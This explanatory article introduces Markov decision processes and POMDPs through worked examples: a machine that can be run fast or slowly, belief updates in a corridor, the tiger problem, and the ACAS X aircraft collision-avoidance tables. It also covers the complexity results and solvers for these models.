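# Markov Decision Processes and POMDPs for Analysing How AI Agents Decide and Fail

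## Markov decision processes and hidden states: the basic model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world that is partly random. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the current state and receives a numerical reward. The world then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) works the same way, except that the agent does not see the state directly and must choose actions based on signals about it, which may be noisy or incomplete. An agent can be anything that chooses actions, from a thermostat to a mail-order firm.

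The models grew out of operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, inventories and fleets. They are now the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act. They suit the study of failure because the analyst must specify how the world changes, what the agent can see and what counts as good. The analyst can then compute how the best possible agent would behave and how often even that agent would fail.

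### States, actions and values

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build an MDP from four objects:

- S, a set of states. A state is everything about the world at one moment that matters for what happens next.
- A, a set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′), the transition function: the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
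- R(s, a), the reward function: the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

T and R are defined using the Markov property, which means that, given the present state and action, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the next state. Whether this property holds depends largely on how the analyst defines the states. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, considered a machine that produces items and has several sources of trouble. The chance that each source causes a breakdown depends on how many items the machine has made since someone last examined that source. Defining the state only as "working" would leave out too much, because two working machines with different pasts can face different risks. Bellman instead defined the state as the list of these counts, one for each source of trouble, so that the rest of the machine's past is not needed to predict its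 next state.

A policy π is a rule that gives an action in every state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum also equals the expected undiscounted total when the run has a chance of 1 − γ of ending after each step. A γ of 0.9 then corresponds to an average run of ten steps, and a γ of 0.99 to an average run of a hundred.

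The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows π. Since the return is one reward plus a discounted remainder, the values of neighbouring states constrain each other:

Vπ(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, π(s), s′) Vπ(s′)

There is one such linear equation for each state, and for γ below 1 they have exactly one joint solution. To find the best behaviour, replace the policy's action by the best available one. The result is the Bellman equation for the optimal value V*:

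V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ]

An agent that always picks an action attaining the maximum acts optimally from every starting state. It doesn't need to remember the past or track the time, because with discounting over an infinite horizon, the expected time remaining is always the same.

The maximum makes the equation nonlinear, so linear algebra alone cannot solve it. Value iteration solves it by repeated updates, starting from V₀(s) = 0 for every state. Each sweep updates every state once. For each action in a state, the update adds the immediate reward to the discounted average of the current values of the possible next states, and the largest of these sums becomes the state's new value. After t sweeps, Vₜ(s) is the best expected return obtainable with t steps to go, and it approaches V*(s) as t grows. In practice, one stops when a sweep changes no value by more than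 some small ε. The policy read off at that point falls short of the optimum by at most 2εγ/(1 − γ) in any state, which is 18ε at γ = 0.9 and 198ε at γ = 0.99.

### A machine that can run fast or slowly

A machine simpler than Bellman's illustrates all of this. It has two states, working and broken. At each step, the operator can run a working machine fast, for a reward of 2 and a 0.1 probability of breaking it, or slowly, for a reward of 1 and a 0.01 probability of breaking it. The operator receives the reward even if the machine breaks on that step. Broken is an absorbing state, which means the machine never leaves it, and it gives no reward.

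Because the broken state is worth 0, we only need to solve one equation for each policy. Running fast gives V = 2 + γ × 0.9 × V, so V = 2/(1 − 0.9γ). Running slowly gives V = 1/(1 − 0.99γ).

| | Always fast | Always slow |
|---|---|---|
| Value at γ = 0.9 | 10.5 | 9.2 |
| Value at γ = 0.99 | 18.3 | 50.3 |
| Chance of breaking within ten steps | 65% | 10% |

The machine is the same in both rows of values. The operator with the lower discount factor wears it out, which is optimal under the model. The two policies have equal value at a discount factor of about 0.926. A fast step earns 1 more than a slow one but raises the probability of losing the machine by 0.09, so running slowly is better once the discounted value of having a working machine at the next step exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11.1. At γ = 0.9, this value stays below that threshold.

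Value iteration at γ = 0.99 discovers this only gradually. The sweeps give the following values for a working machine:

| Sweep (steps to go) | Fast now, then the best | Slow now, then the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.78 | 2.96 |
| 3 | 5.37 | 4.71 |
| 8 | 11.06 | 10.97 |
| 9 | 11.85 | 11.84 |
| 10 | 12.56 | 12.62 |

With nine or fewer steps to go, it is best to run the machine fast, because there is little future reward left to protect. With ten or more, it is better to run it slowly. The policy is therefore already right at the tenth sweep, when the computed value is 12.6 and the true value is 50.3. It takes more than two hundred further sweeps before the value changes by less than 0.01 per sweep. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the best policy often emerges long before the values converge.

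Regret measures how much less reward an agent obtains than a reference policy would. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey, uses the optimal policy as the reference. By this measure, an operator who runs the machine fast at γ = 0.99 has a regret of about 32. When nobody knows the true process, one can take the worst-case regret over a class of candidate processes.

### The probability of failure as a value

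The 65% and 10% in the table look like a different kind of quantity from the values above them, but the same recursion produces them. Charge the agent 1 when it enters the failure state and 0 on every other step, and do not discount. A run that ends in failure then costs exactly 1 and any other run costs 0, so the expected total cost is the probability of failure. For the machine, with p as the chance of breaking per step and Fₖ as the chance of breaking within k steps,

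Fₖ = p + (1 − p) Fₖ₋₁, with F₀ = 0.

Fast running gives 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and reaches 0.651 at the tenth step. Slow running gets to 0.096.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) gives the general result for processes with "error states", such as a chemical plant whose pressure is high enough to cause an explosion. Its setup differs slightly in that it adds one extra absorbing state after the error states and applies the penalty on the transition into it, so that an agent that starts in an error state also gets the correct risk of 1. With this result, any method for computing or learning values can also compute or learn the risk of failure.

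Over an unlimited horizon, fast and slow running have the same undiscounted cost, because both eventually break the machine with probability 1. Comparing them without a discount therefore requires the modeller to choose a finite horizon, such as ten steps. With γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is the probability that the machine breaks during a run that has a 10% chance of ending after each step. This probability is 0.53 for fast running and 0.09 for slow running.

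Without discounting, the Bellman equation may also have more than one solution. Suppose the operator can switch the machine off for good. For the off state the equation becomes F(off) = F(off), which any number satisfies, although the true risk is 0. In *J-P*, a technical report on verifying programs that flip coins, Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024) prove that, for non-negative rewards or costs, the correct values are the smallest non-negative solution of the equations. Their proof covers processes with infinitely many states and infinite rewards, where earlier versions of the theorem did not apply.

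Geibel and Wysotzki argue that writing a large penalty for failure into the reward will generally steer the agent away from the error states but leaves the remaining risk unknown, so the risk still has to be calculated separately. In the machine example, with γ = 0.9, fast running is optimal when the penalty for breaking is 3, and slow running is optimal when it is 4. The ten-step risk falls from 65% to 10% as the penalty crosses a threshold near 3.1, but the size of the penalty doesn't reveal either percentage. The variance of the return is not a substitute for the risk either. In their grid-world example, a policy that heads straight for the error states has no higher variance than one that heads straight for the goal. Geibel and Wysotzki prefer to keep two value functions, one for reward and one for risk, and to maximise reward subject to a limit on risk. With a limit of 20% over ten steps,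 the machine's operator could run it fast for one step and would have to run it slowly for the other nine.

### Hidden states and beliefs

So far the operator has always known whether the machine was working. A POMDP drops that assumption and adds two objects to the MDP's four: Ω, a set of observations, and O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent observes o after taking action a and landing in state s′. The full tuple is (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). The agent still aims to maximise expected return, but it can no longer look up the best action for its current state because it does not know which state it is in.

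An agent that cannot observe the state directly does badly if it chooses actions from its latest observation alone. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that an agent without memory does the same thing in every place that looks the same, so a deterministic rule easily traps it in a loop. Choosing at random among actions helps somewhat, because the agent then sometimes does the right thing in each of these places, but giving the agent memory helps more.

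Their example is a corridor of four squares, with a goal at square 3. The other three squares look identical to each other but different from the goal. The agent is equally likely to start on any of these three squares, and it can try to move east or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. If the agent runs into the end of the corridor, it stays where it is.

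The agent should maintain a belief, which is the probability of each possible state given the actions and observations so far. The initial belief is (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3). When the agent moves east and again sees a blank square, Bayes' rule updates the belief in two steps.

1. Predict. Push the old belief through the transition function. Square 3 gets 0.9 × 1/3 from square 2 and 0.1 × 1/3 from square 4, which makes 0.333. The same calculation for the other squares gives (0.067, 0.300, 0.333, 0.300).
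2. Correct. Multiply each entry by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescale so that the entries add up to 1. A blank square is impossible at the goal and certain elsewhere, so the third entry drops to 0 and the others grow by half, to (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450).

A second move east, followed by another blank square, gives (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736), so the agent has probably reached the eastern end. At the start, moving east or west each had a one in three chance of reaching the goal on the next move. Now moving west reaches it with probability 0.68 and moving east with probability 0.22. A memoryless rule has to treat these two situations alike because the agent sees a blank square in both.

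For a general POMDP the new belief b′ after action a and observation o is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the prediction, the factor O the correction, and the denominator the total probability of the observation, which does the rescaling.

### The belief as a state

A policy for a POMDP could in principle list an action for every possible history. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* points out that histories grow without limit and that the size of such a policy grows exponentially with their length. With two possible observations per step, there are 1,024 observation sequences of length ten, while the belief in the corridor remains a list of four numbers however many steps the agent takes.

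An agent can choose actions as well from its belief as from the full history. The expected reward of an action is the average of R(s, a) over the belief. The probability of the next observation depends only on the belief and the action, and the updated belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the new observation. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give every plan the same expected future reward, so an action that is best after one is best after the other. In statistical terms, the belief is a sufficient statistic for the history.

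A single best guess about the state is not enough for choosing an action well. An agent that is 51% sure it is at a given location and one that is 99% sure have the same best guess, but the less certain agent may do better to stop and read a sign.

It follows that a POMDP is an ordinary MDP in disguise, with beliefs in the place of states. This is the belief MDP. Its reward for action a is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), so an operator who gives a machine a 60% chance of working expects 1.2 from a fast step. Its transitions are random only because the next observation is, since the observation then fixes the next belief. Writing b(a, o) for the belief that the update formula produces from b, a and o, the Bellman equation becomes

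V*(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V*(b(a, o)) ]

where Pr(o | a, b) = Σₛ′ O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s).

The equation for beliefs has the same form as the one for visible states, but it is much harder to solve. Even a two-state problem has a continuum of beliefs, so value iteration can no longer update them one by one. Exact methods exist but soon require too much computation.

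In the belief MDP, the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge this oddity and answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so its probabilities match the true frequencies and the believed reward equals the true expected reward. The reduction to a belief MDP therefore depends on the model being correct. If the agent's moves in the corridor went the wrong way half the time, but its model still put the chance at one in ten, its beliefs would be wrong even if it applied Bayes' rule correctly. After two moves east and two blank squares, it would calculate a probability of 74% for square 4, when the right figure would be 17%. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) states explicitly that in a POMDP only the current state is unknown, and the decision maker knows all the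 probabilities. One can extend the model to an unknown probability by making it part of the hidden state, but it is harder to extend the model to an agent that is itself part of the world it models.

### Origins

Bellman's 1957 paper, written at the RAND Corporation, grew out of an equipment replacement problem. It studies the recurrence behind value iteration and shows that, with N steps to go, the best total approaches N times a constant that does not depend on the starting state. The proof requires every state to be reachable from every other in a single step, a condition that suits a factory with a repair crew but fails for the machine above, which stays broken. Ronald Howard came to the subject through a mail-order problem. According to Howard (2002), the retailer Sears, Roebuck wanted to know which customers should get catalogues, and value iteration on a model with about fifty states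 found a policy that gave up some immediate return for better prospects later. The predicted gain was a few per cent of the catalogue's profits, or several million dollars a year, and results from the full customer list later closely matched the prediction. Because the computer runs were slow, Howard developed policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Howard published the method in a 1960 book, which could not mention Sears for confidentiality reasons.

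Howard pictured an MDP as a frog jumping between lily pads, and Monahan describes a POMDP as the same pond in fog. Monahan credits Alvin Drake with the first explicit model of this kind and Charlotte Striebel with the proof, for a wide class of control problems, that the belief is sufficient for choosing the best action. At about the same time, Åström (1965) treated the finite-horizon problem as one of control engineering in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) proved in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* that with finitely many steps to go, the optimal value is a convex function of the belief made of finitely many flat pieces. A computer can store such a function exactly, and they gave an algorithm for computing it, again using machine maintenance as the example. Kaelbling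 and colleagues brought this work to artificial intelligence in 1998, along with a faster algorithm. They open with a robot that has a map of an office building but cannot be sure of its location, because its wheels overshoot and some corridors look like corners.

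## The tiger problem: when to look and when to act

An agent that cannot see the state has to judge when it knows enough to act. Kaelbling and colleagues reduce this judgement to a puzzle with two states. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the safe door earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1. Listening doesn't move the tiger, and the agent hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85. The puzzle is a standard small test for planning programs, and researchers have recently given it to language models too.

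### How much listening pays

By Bayes' rule, each sound multiplies the odds in favour of the side it came from by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Sounds from opposite sides cancel out, so the agent's belief depends only on the lead, which is how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the leading side, opening the other door has an expected payoff of 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100.

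Suppose first that the game ends when the agent opens a door, there is no discounting, and the agent may listen as often as it likes. The table compares rules of the form "listen until the lead reaches n, then open". Such a rule needs an average of n(2p − 1)/0.7 sounds.

| Lead at which the agent opens | Belief p | Expected payoff of opening | Average number of sounds | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
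| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.850 | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The best rule is to listen until the lead reaches three. Opening a door at a lead of two is already worth 6.7, but reaching a lead of three raises the payoff by 2.7 and takes only 1.6 more sounds on average, each of which subtracts 1 from the reward. At a lead of three the agent should stop listening, because even perfect knowledge could add no more than 0.6, which is less than the 1 it would lose by listening again.

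The value of information is the amount by which it raises the expected payoff of the agent's later choices, before subtracting its cost. An agent that must open a door immediately expects −45, and one that may listen once first expects −6.5 from opening a door, so the sound is worth 38.5. Information that cannot change the choice is worth nothing. Suppose an agent with a lead of two may listen once more and must then open a door. The same door remains the better one whether the new sound raises the belief to 0.995 or lowers it to 0.85. The expected payoff of opening is still 6.7, and listening has cost 1. In the unrestricted game, the extra sound is worth its cost because an agent that hears a contradictory sound can keep listening.

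Even the best rule opens the tiger's door about once in 183 games. Waiting for a lead of four would reduce this to about once in 1,000, but the agent would need 1.5 more sounds on average, which outweighs the 0.5 gain in expected reward from opening a door. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were 1,000 instead of 100, a lead of four would be best, but the agent would still sometimes choose wrongly. No finite number of sounds gives certainty, so every agent that opens a door accepts some risk. An observer who sees an agent meet the tiger once therefore learns little about whether it reasoned badly.

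### When the game repeats

In the original puzzle, opening a door starts a new round with the tiger placed at random, and the agent maximises its discounted return. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the optimal policy is then to open a door at a lead of two. The chance of opening the tiger's door rises from 0.5% to 3.0%, although the agent's hearing and the payoffs are the same.

The agent accepts less certainty in the repeated game because listening delays the next reward. Without discounting, opening at a lead of two earns 4.0 per round. A round lasts 3.7 steps on average, including the opening, so the agent earns 1.08 per step. Waiting for a lead of three earns more per round, 5.2, but only 0.98 per step. Discounting also favours opening earlier. Even in the one-shot game, a lead of two is better once the discount factor falls below about 0.90.

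Kaelbling and colleagues also tested less accurate hearing, with each sound right only 65% of the time. The optimal policy then waits until one side leads by five sounds, which takes about 15 sounds on average. The agent listens far longer, but its belief reaches only 0.957, so it picks the wrong door more often, 4.3% of the time.

An agent can follow either policy by keeping count of the lead, without calculating any probabilities. The counter needs five positions with good hearing and eleven with poor hearing. There is no known limit, based on the size of the problem, on how much memory an optimal policy of this kind may need.

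### Alpha vectors

Each of the flat pieces that Smallwood and Sondik found in the optimal value function comes from a single plan. With one step left there are three plans, and each has one payoff if the tiger is on the left and another if it is on the right:

- listen: (−1, −1)
- open the left door: (−100, 10)
- open the right door: (10, −100)

Each list is an alpha vector, which gives a plan's expected return from every possible state. The plan's value at a given belief is the average of these returns, weighted by the probability the belief assigns to each state. This value forms a straight line when plotted against the probability that the tiger is on the left. The agent picks the plan whose line is highest at its current belief, so the optimal value function is the upper edge of all the lines, which makes it piecewise linear and convex. With one step left, the function is flat at −1 for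 beliefs between 0.1 and 0.9, where listening is best, and rises steeply on both sides.

With more steps left, a plan is a tree that starts with an action and has a smaller plan for each observation that may come next. One two-step plan is to listen, then open the right door after a sound on the left but listen again after a sound on the right. If the tiger is on the left, the plan's value is −1 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−1) = 7.35. If it is on the right, the value is −1 + 0.15 × (−100) + 0.85 × (−1) = −16.85. The full two-step value function consists of five such lines, one for each plan, and all five plans start by listening. If the agent opened a door first, it would face a new pair of doors with one step left and could then do no better than listen.

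Because the value function is convex, the value at the current belief is never higher than the average value of the beliefs that a new sound could produce. Free information therefore never lowers the expected value for an agent with a correct model.

The difficulty is that the number of plans grows so quickly. A new plan combines one of |A| actions with a choice of an old plan for each of the |Ω| observations, so a set of |V| old plans produces |A| × |V|^|Ω| new ones. For the tiger problem, that gives 3 plans with one step left, 27 with two, 2,187 with three and more than 14 million with four. Most are unnecessary because, at every belief, some other plan does at least as well. Only five of the 27 two-step plans are needed. Discarding the rest at each step keeps the tiger problem small. In its discounted version, the number of pieces in the value function stays finite even over an unlimited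 horizon, though in some other problems it grows without end.

### Why no general method is fast

Better programming cannot remove this difficulty altogether. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that optimal planning with hidden states is PSPACE-complete, whereas ordinary MDPs can be solved in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, so planning with hidden states is probably even harder than the NP-complete problems. The paper also shows that an agent most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy with polynomial memory and computation while it acts, no matter how much computation was done beforehand.

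Accepting a slightly worse policy does not avoid the problem in general. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, conclude that a policy's designer must choose between guaranteed near-optimal performance and efficient computation, unless some widely believed conjectures about computation are false.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that, over an infinite horizon, it is undecidable whether a POMDP has a policy that reaches a given level of performance. No program can answer this question correctly for every POMDP, although many individual cases, including the tiger problem, are easy. The same kind of limit applies to checking whether an arbitrary program will behave safely.

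How much undecidability matters in practice depends on the objective. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that value iteration can approximate a discounted value as closely as one likes, because rewards far in the future count for almost nothing. Undecidability then affects only the exact comparison with a threshold. The chance of ever reaching a goal is much harder to approximate, because no discount shrinks the distant future. Even if the best achievable chance is guaranteed to be either above 2/3 or below 1/3, no algorithm can always tell which. By contrast, the best chance of staying out of a set of bad states forever can be approximated in every POMDP. In this sense, whether an agent could avoid a crash is an easier question than whether it could eventually complete a task.

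Small problems can be undecidable too. A POMDP whose observations reveal nothing is essentially a probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves randomly between a few states in response to a sequence of inputs. Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, constructs one such machine with seven states. No algorithm can decide, for every set of starting probabilities, whether some sequence of inputs leads to the accepting state with probability above 1/7. Since the machine is fixed, the difficulty comes from the unlimited length of the input sequences, not the number of states. Rote uses these sequences to encode a word-matching puzzle already known to be undecidable.

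### Solvers that sample

Practical solvers concentrate on the beliefs an agent is likely to have. In the repeated tiger problem, an agent that starts undecided and follows the optimal policy only ever holds five beliefs, one for each lead from two on the left to two on the right, so there is no need to calculate the best action for any other belief.

Point-based solvers exploit this by sampling beliefs and keeping only the alpha vectors that are best at one or more of them. *SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) describes a solver that builds a tree of beliefs reachable from the starting one and tries to restrict it to those reachable under optimal behaviour. These beliefs aren't known in advance, so the solver maintains two bounds on the optimal value. The alpha vectors give the lower bound, since each one is the value of a plan the agent could follow. The upper bound can start from the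 value the agent would have if it could see the state. In the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.95, listening forever gives a lower bound of −20, being able to see the tiger would give an upper bound of 200, and the true value is 19.4. The solver explores the tree by following actions with high upper bounds and observations that contribute most to the gap between the bounds, updating both bounds along the way. It stops when the gap at the starting belief is small enough or time runs out.

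Earlier solvers could take hours on problems with a dozen states, while point-based ones solved problems with hundreds of states in seconds. Kurniawati and colleagues also point out that a good policy is easy to compute given a small set of beliefs that covers everything an optimal agent would encounter. If such a set exists but isn't supplied, the problem is NP-hard, so the solver has to rely on heuristics to find the set.

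Other solvers plan only for the agent's current situation. POMCP, introduced in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010), represents the belief as a set of sampled states and searches a tree of possible futures by simulating them. It needs only a simulator that produces the next state, observation and reward, not a table of probabilities. Silver and Veness tested it on a version of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and a partially observed Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶.

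POMCP returns an action and an estimate of its value, but no bounds on the error. This matters when failures are rare and severe. If a planner simulates opening a door 30 times at a lead of two, there is a 40% chance that none of the simulations meets the tiger. The planner then estimates the expected reward at 10 instead of 6.7. More simulations make this error less likely, but the estimate alone doesn't show whether it has occurred.

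Other solvers' bounds also differ in what they guarantee. Fijalkow and colleagues note that heuristic search value iteration, a point-based method that SARSOP builds on, provably closes the gap between its bounds, but only for discounted objectives. The verification programs PRISM and Storm give valid bounds on undiscounted probabilities of reaching a target, but there is no general guarantee that these bounds will meet. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (2026) uses bounds in planning while the agent acts. It saves computation by ignoring future observations at some points in the search tree, and calculates an upper and a lower bound on each action's value. Restoring observations never loosens either bound, and restoring all of them makes both bounds equal the true value but eliminates the computational saving.

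### Problems with informative observations

The hardness results are about the worst case, and the cases behind them often have observations that say little or nothing about the state. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, ask what becomes possible when every observation is at least somewhat informative. Their condition, observability, requires that for any two beliefs b and b′, the resulting probabilities of the observations differ by at least a fraction c of the difference between the beliefs:

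‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ c ‖b − b′‖₁

Here O is the table of observation probabilities for each state, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. For listening in the tiger problem, c is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, and with the poorer hearing it is 0.3. The condition does not restrict how the world changes. Golowich and colleagues regard this as realistic because a designer can often add better sensors but can rarely change the system's dynamics.

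Under this condition an agent quickly forgets a wrong starting belief. If it starts with a uniform belief, the expected difference between its belief and the correct one after t steps is at most (1 − c⁴)ᵗ times the number of states. A planner therefore needs only a short stretch of recent history. The number of such stretches is quasipolynomial, meaning it grows like the size of the problem raised to a power that grows only logarithmically. Golowich and colleagues also show that, under a standard conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm exists even for these problems.

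*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) obtains a similar result from a weaker condition. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation alone is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. For listening in the tiger problem, ρ is 0.85. Over a long enough recent stretch, at least one guess was almost certainly right, and an agent that knew which one could discard everything before it. The agent does not know, so the planner keeps a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess. A linear program finds the best ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the best c is NP-hard.

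Neither paper gives the constants in its running time, but setting them all to 1 gives a rough idea of the scale. The example here is a problem with two states, three actions and two observations, run for 100 steps with each reward between 0 and 1 and an error tolerance of 0.1. There are about 10⁷⁸ possible histories of that length.

| Accuracy of each observation | Steps of computation, Golowich and colleagues | Steps of computation, Dobson and colleagues |
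|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10²⁷ | 10³³ |
| 65% | 10⁷³² | 10⁴³ |

With the less accurate observations, the older bound is far larger than the number of histories, so it is vacuous. The newer bound is much smaller, but 10⁴³ steps is still impractical for a problem of this size. The theorems establish how running time grows with problem size, and they give no reason to expect these algorithms to beat SARSOP on a small problem.

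Fijalkow and colleagues instead restrict how uncertainty can arise. In their posterior-deterministic POMDPs, the current state, action and observation determine the next state, so once an agent knows the state, it knows every later state too. For this class, an algorithm can approximate the best chance of reaching a goal to any precision, which is impossible for POMDPs in general. The one-shot tiger problem belongs to the class because the tiger stays put while the agent listens. If listening were free, the best chance of finding the reward would be 1. The agent could get as close to this limit as it liked by waiting for larger leads, but could never reach it. The repeated version falls outside the class because opening a door moves the tiger at random and the next observation does not reveal where it went.

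## Aircraft collision avoidance: a decision process put into service

Deciding when to warn airline pilots of a possible collision is a version of the tiger problem with a deadline. A warning too late cannot prevent a collision, and one too early makes pilots climb away from aircraft that would have passed safely. Mykel Kochenderfer and others at MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They modelled the problem as a decision process and computed the best response to each situation in advance. Leslie Kaelbling, first author of the tiger paper, also co-wrote an early report on the method, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010). Regulators in the United States and Europe have approved the version of ACAS X for airliners,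 but airlines do not yet fly with it.

### From rules to a table

Large airliners currently carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which acts in roughly the last minute before a possible collision. Its traffic alerts prompt the crew to look for another aircraft, and its resolution advisories instruct them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. TCAS predicts the paths of both aircraft as straight lines. If they would soon pass too close, TCAS compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds. It then selects the better direction and the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that gives enough separation.

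Pilots do not always respond as TCAS assumes. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had told one crew to descend and the other to climb, but both descended, the second because an air traffic controller had told them to. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advisory to the first crew, which was complying. Engineers later added a rule for this case, but each new rule can affect the others in ways that are hard to predict.

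ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the MDP behind it:

- **State.** For vertical manoeuvres, the state consists of the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and τ, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.
- **Actions.** The actions are the advisories. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 of them, plus "clear of conflict", which means that the crew need do nothing.
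- **Transitions.** The other aircraft accelerates at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay.
- **Costs.** A collision has a large cost. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small one.

The state must include the previous advisory because the penalty for a reversal depends on it. The pilot's response delay follows a geometric distribution, so the chance that the pilot responds in the next second doesn't depend on how long the pilot has already waited, and the state doesn't have to record that time. The variable τ also keeps the table small by reducing all the horizontal motion, which a climb or descent hardly affects, to one number.

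ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also advise turns. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists seven state variables for the turn advisories: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, both speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The five actions are weak and strong turns to either side and "clear of conflict".

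Dynamic programming fills the table backwards from the moment of possible collision. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an advisory. In some state one step before the possible collision, the aircraft will collide with probability 0.30 if the crew receive no advisory and 0.05 if they are told to climb. The expected penalty is then 0.30 without the advisory and 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 with it. The table stores both numbers, and the lower one becomes the penalty for reaching this state when the calculation moves back another step. If the penalty for an advisory were more than 0.25, it would be better to issue none.

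The real problem needs up to ten million states, but Kochenderfer and colleagues could solve it in about ten minutes on a single processor thread of a desktop computer, and the resulting table took up about 300 megabytes. In their simplified plots of the optimal policy, ACAS X delays its advisory when the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, because it may soon become clear which will end up higher. TCAS has no such delay, and seeing one in ACAS X surprised many of the people who had worked on TCAS for years.

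The result is optimal only for the costs the designers chose. As with the penalties that Geibel and Wysotzki discuss, one cannot tell from these costs how often the system will fail. According to Katz and colleagues, the ACAS X team spent 15 months repeatedly simulating the system and adjusting its logic.

### Weighting the table by the belief

The table assumes that the aircraft's sensors reveal the state exactly. In flight they are noisy, so ACAS X keeps a belief, in the form of a set of weighted samples, and updates it every second. To choose an advisory, it averages the table's entries over the belief, a method known as QMDP. With Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) as the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally with full sight of the state, QMDP picks the action with the largest

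Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a).

The following invented costs show the effect. The best action is the one with the lowest expected cost.

| Advisory | Cost if the intruder is above | Cost if it is below | Expected cost at 50% above | Expected cost at 80% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Descend | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

QMDP orders a descent only when the probability that the intruder is above exceeds about 71%. A system that acted on its best guess would order one as soon as it estimated that the intruder was slightly more likely to be above.

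Unlike optimal planning, QMDP computes Q without the observation function O, so it in effect assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. The agent's sensors affect its current belief, but it never chooses an action because of what the action would reveal.

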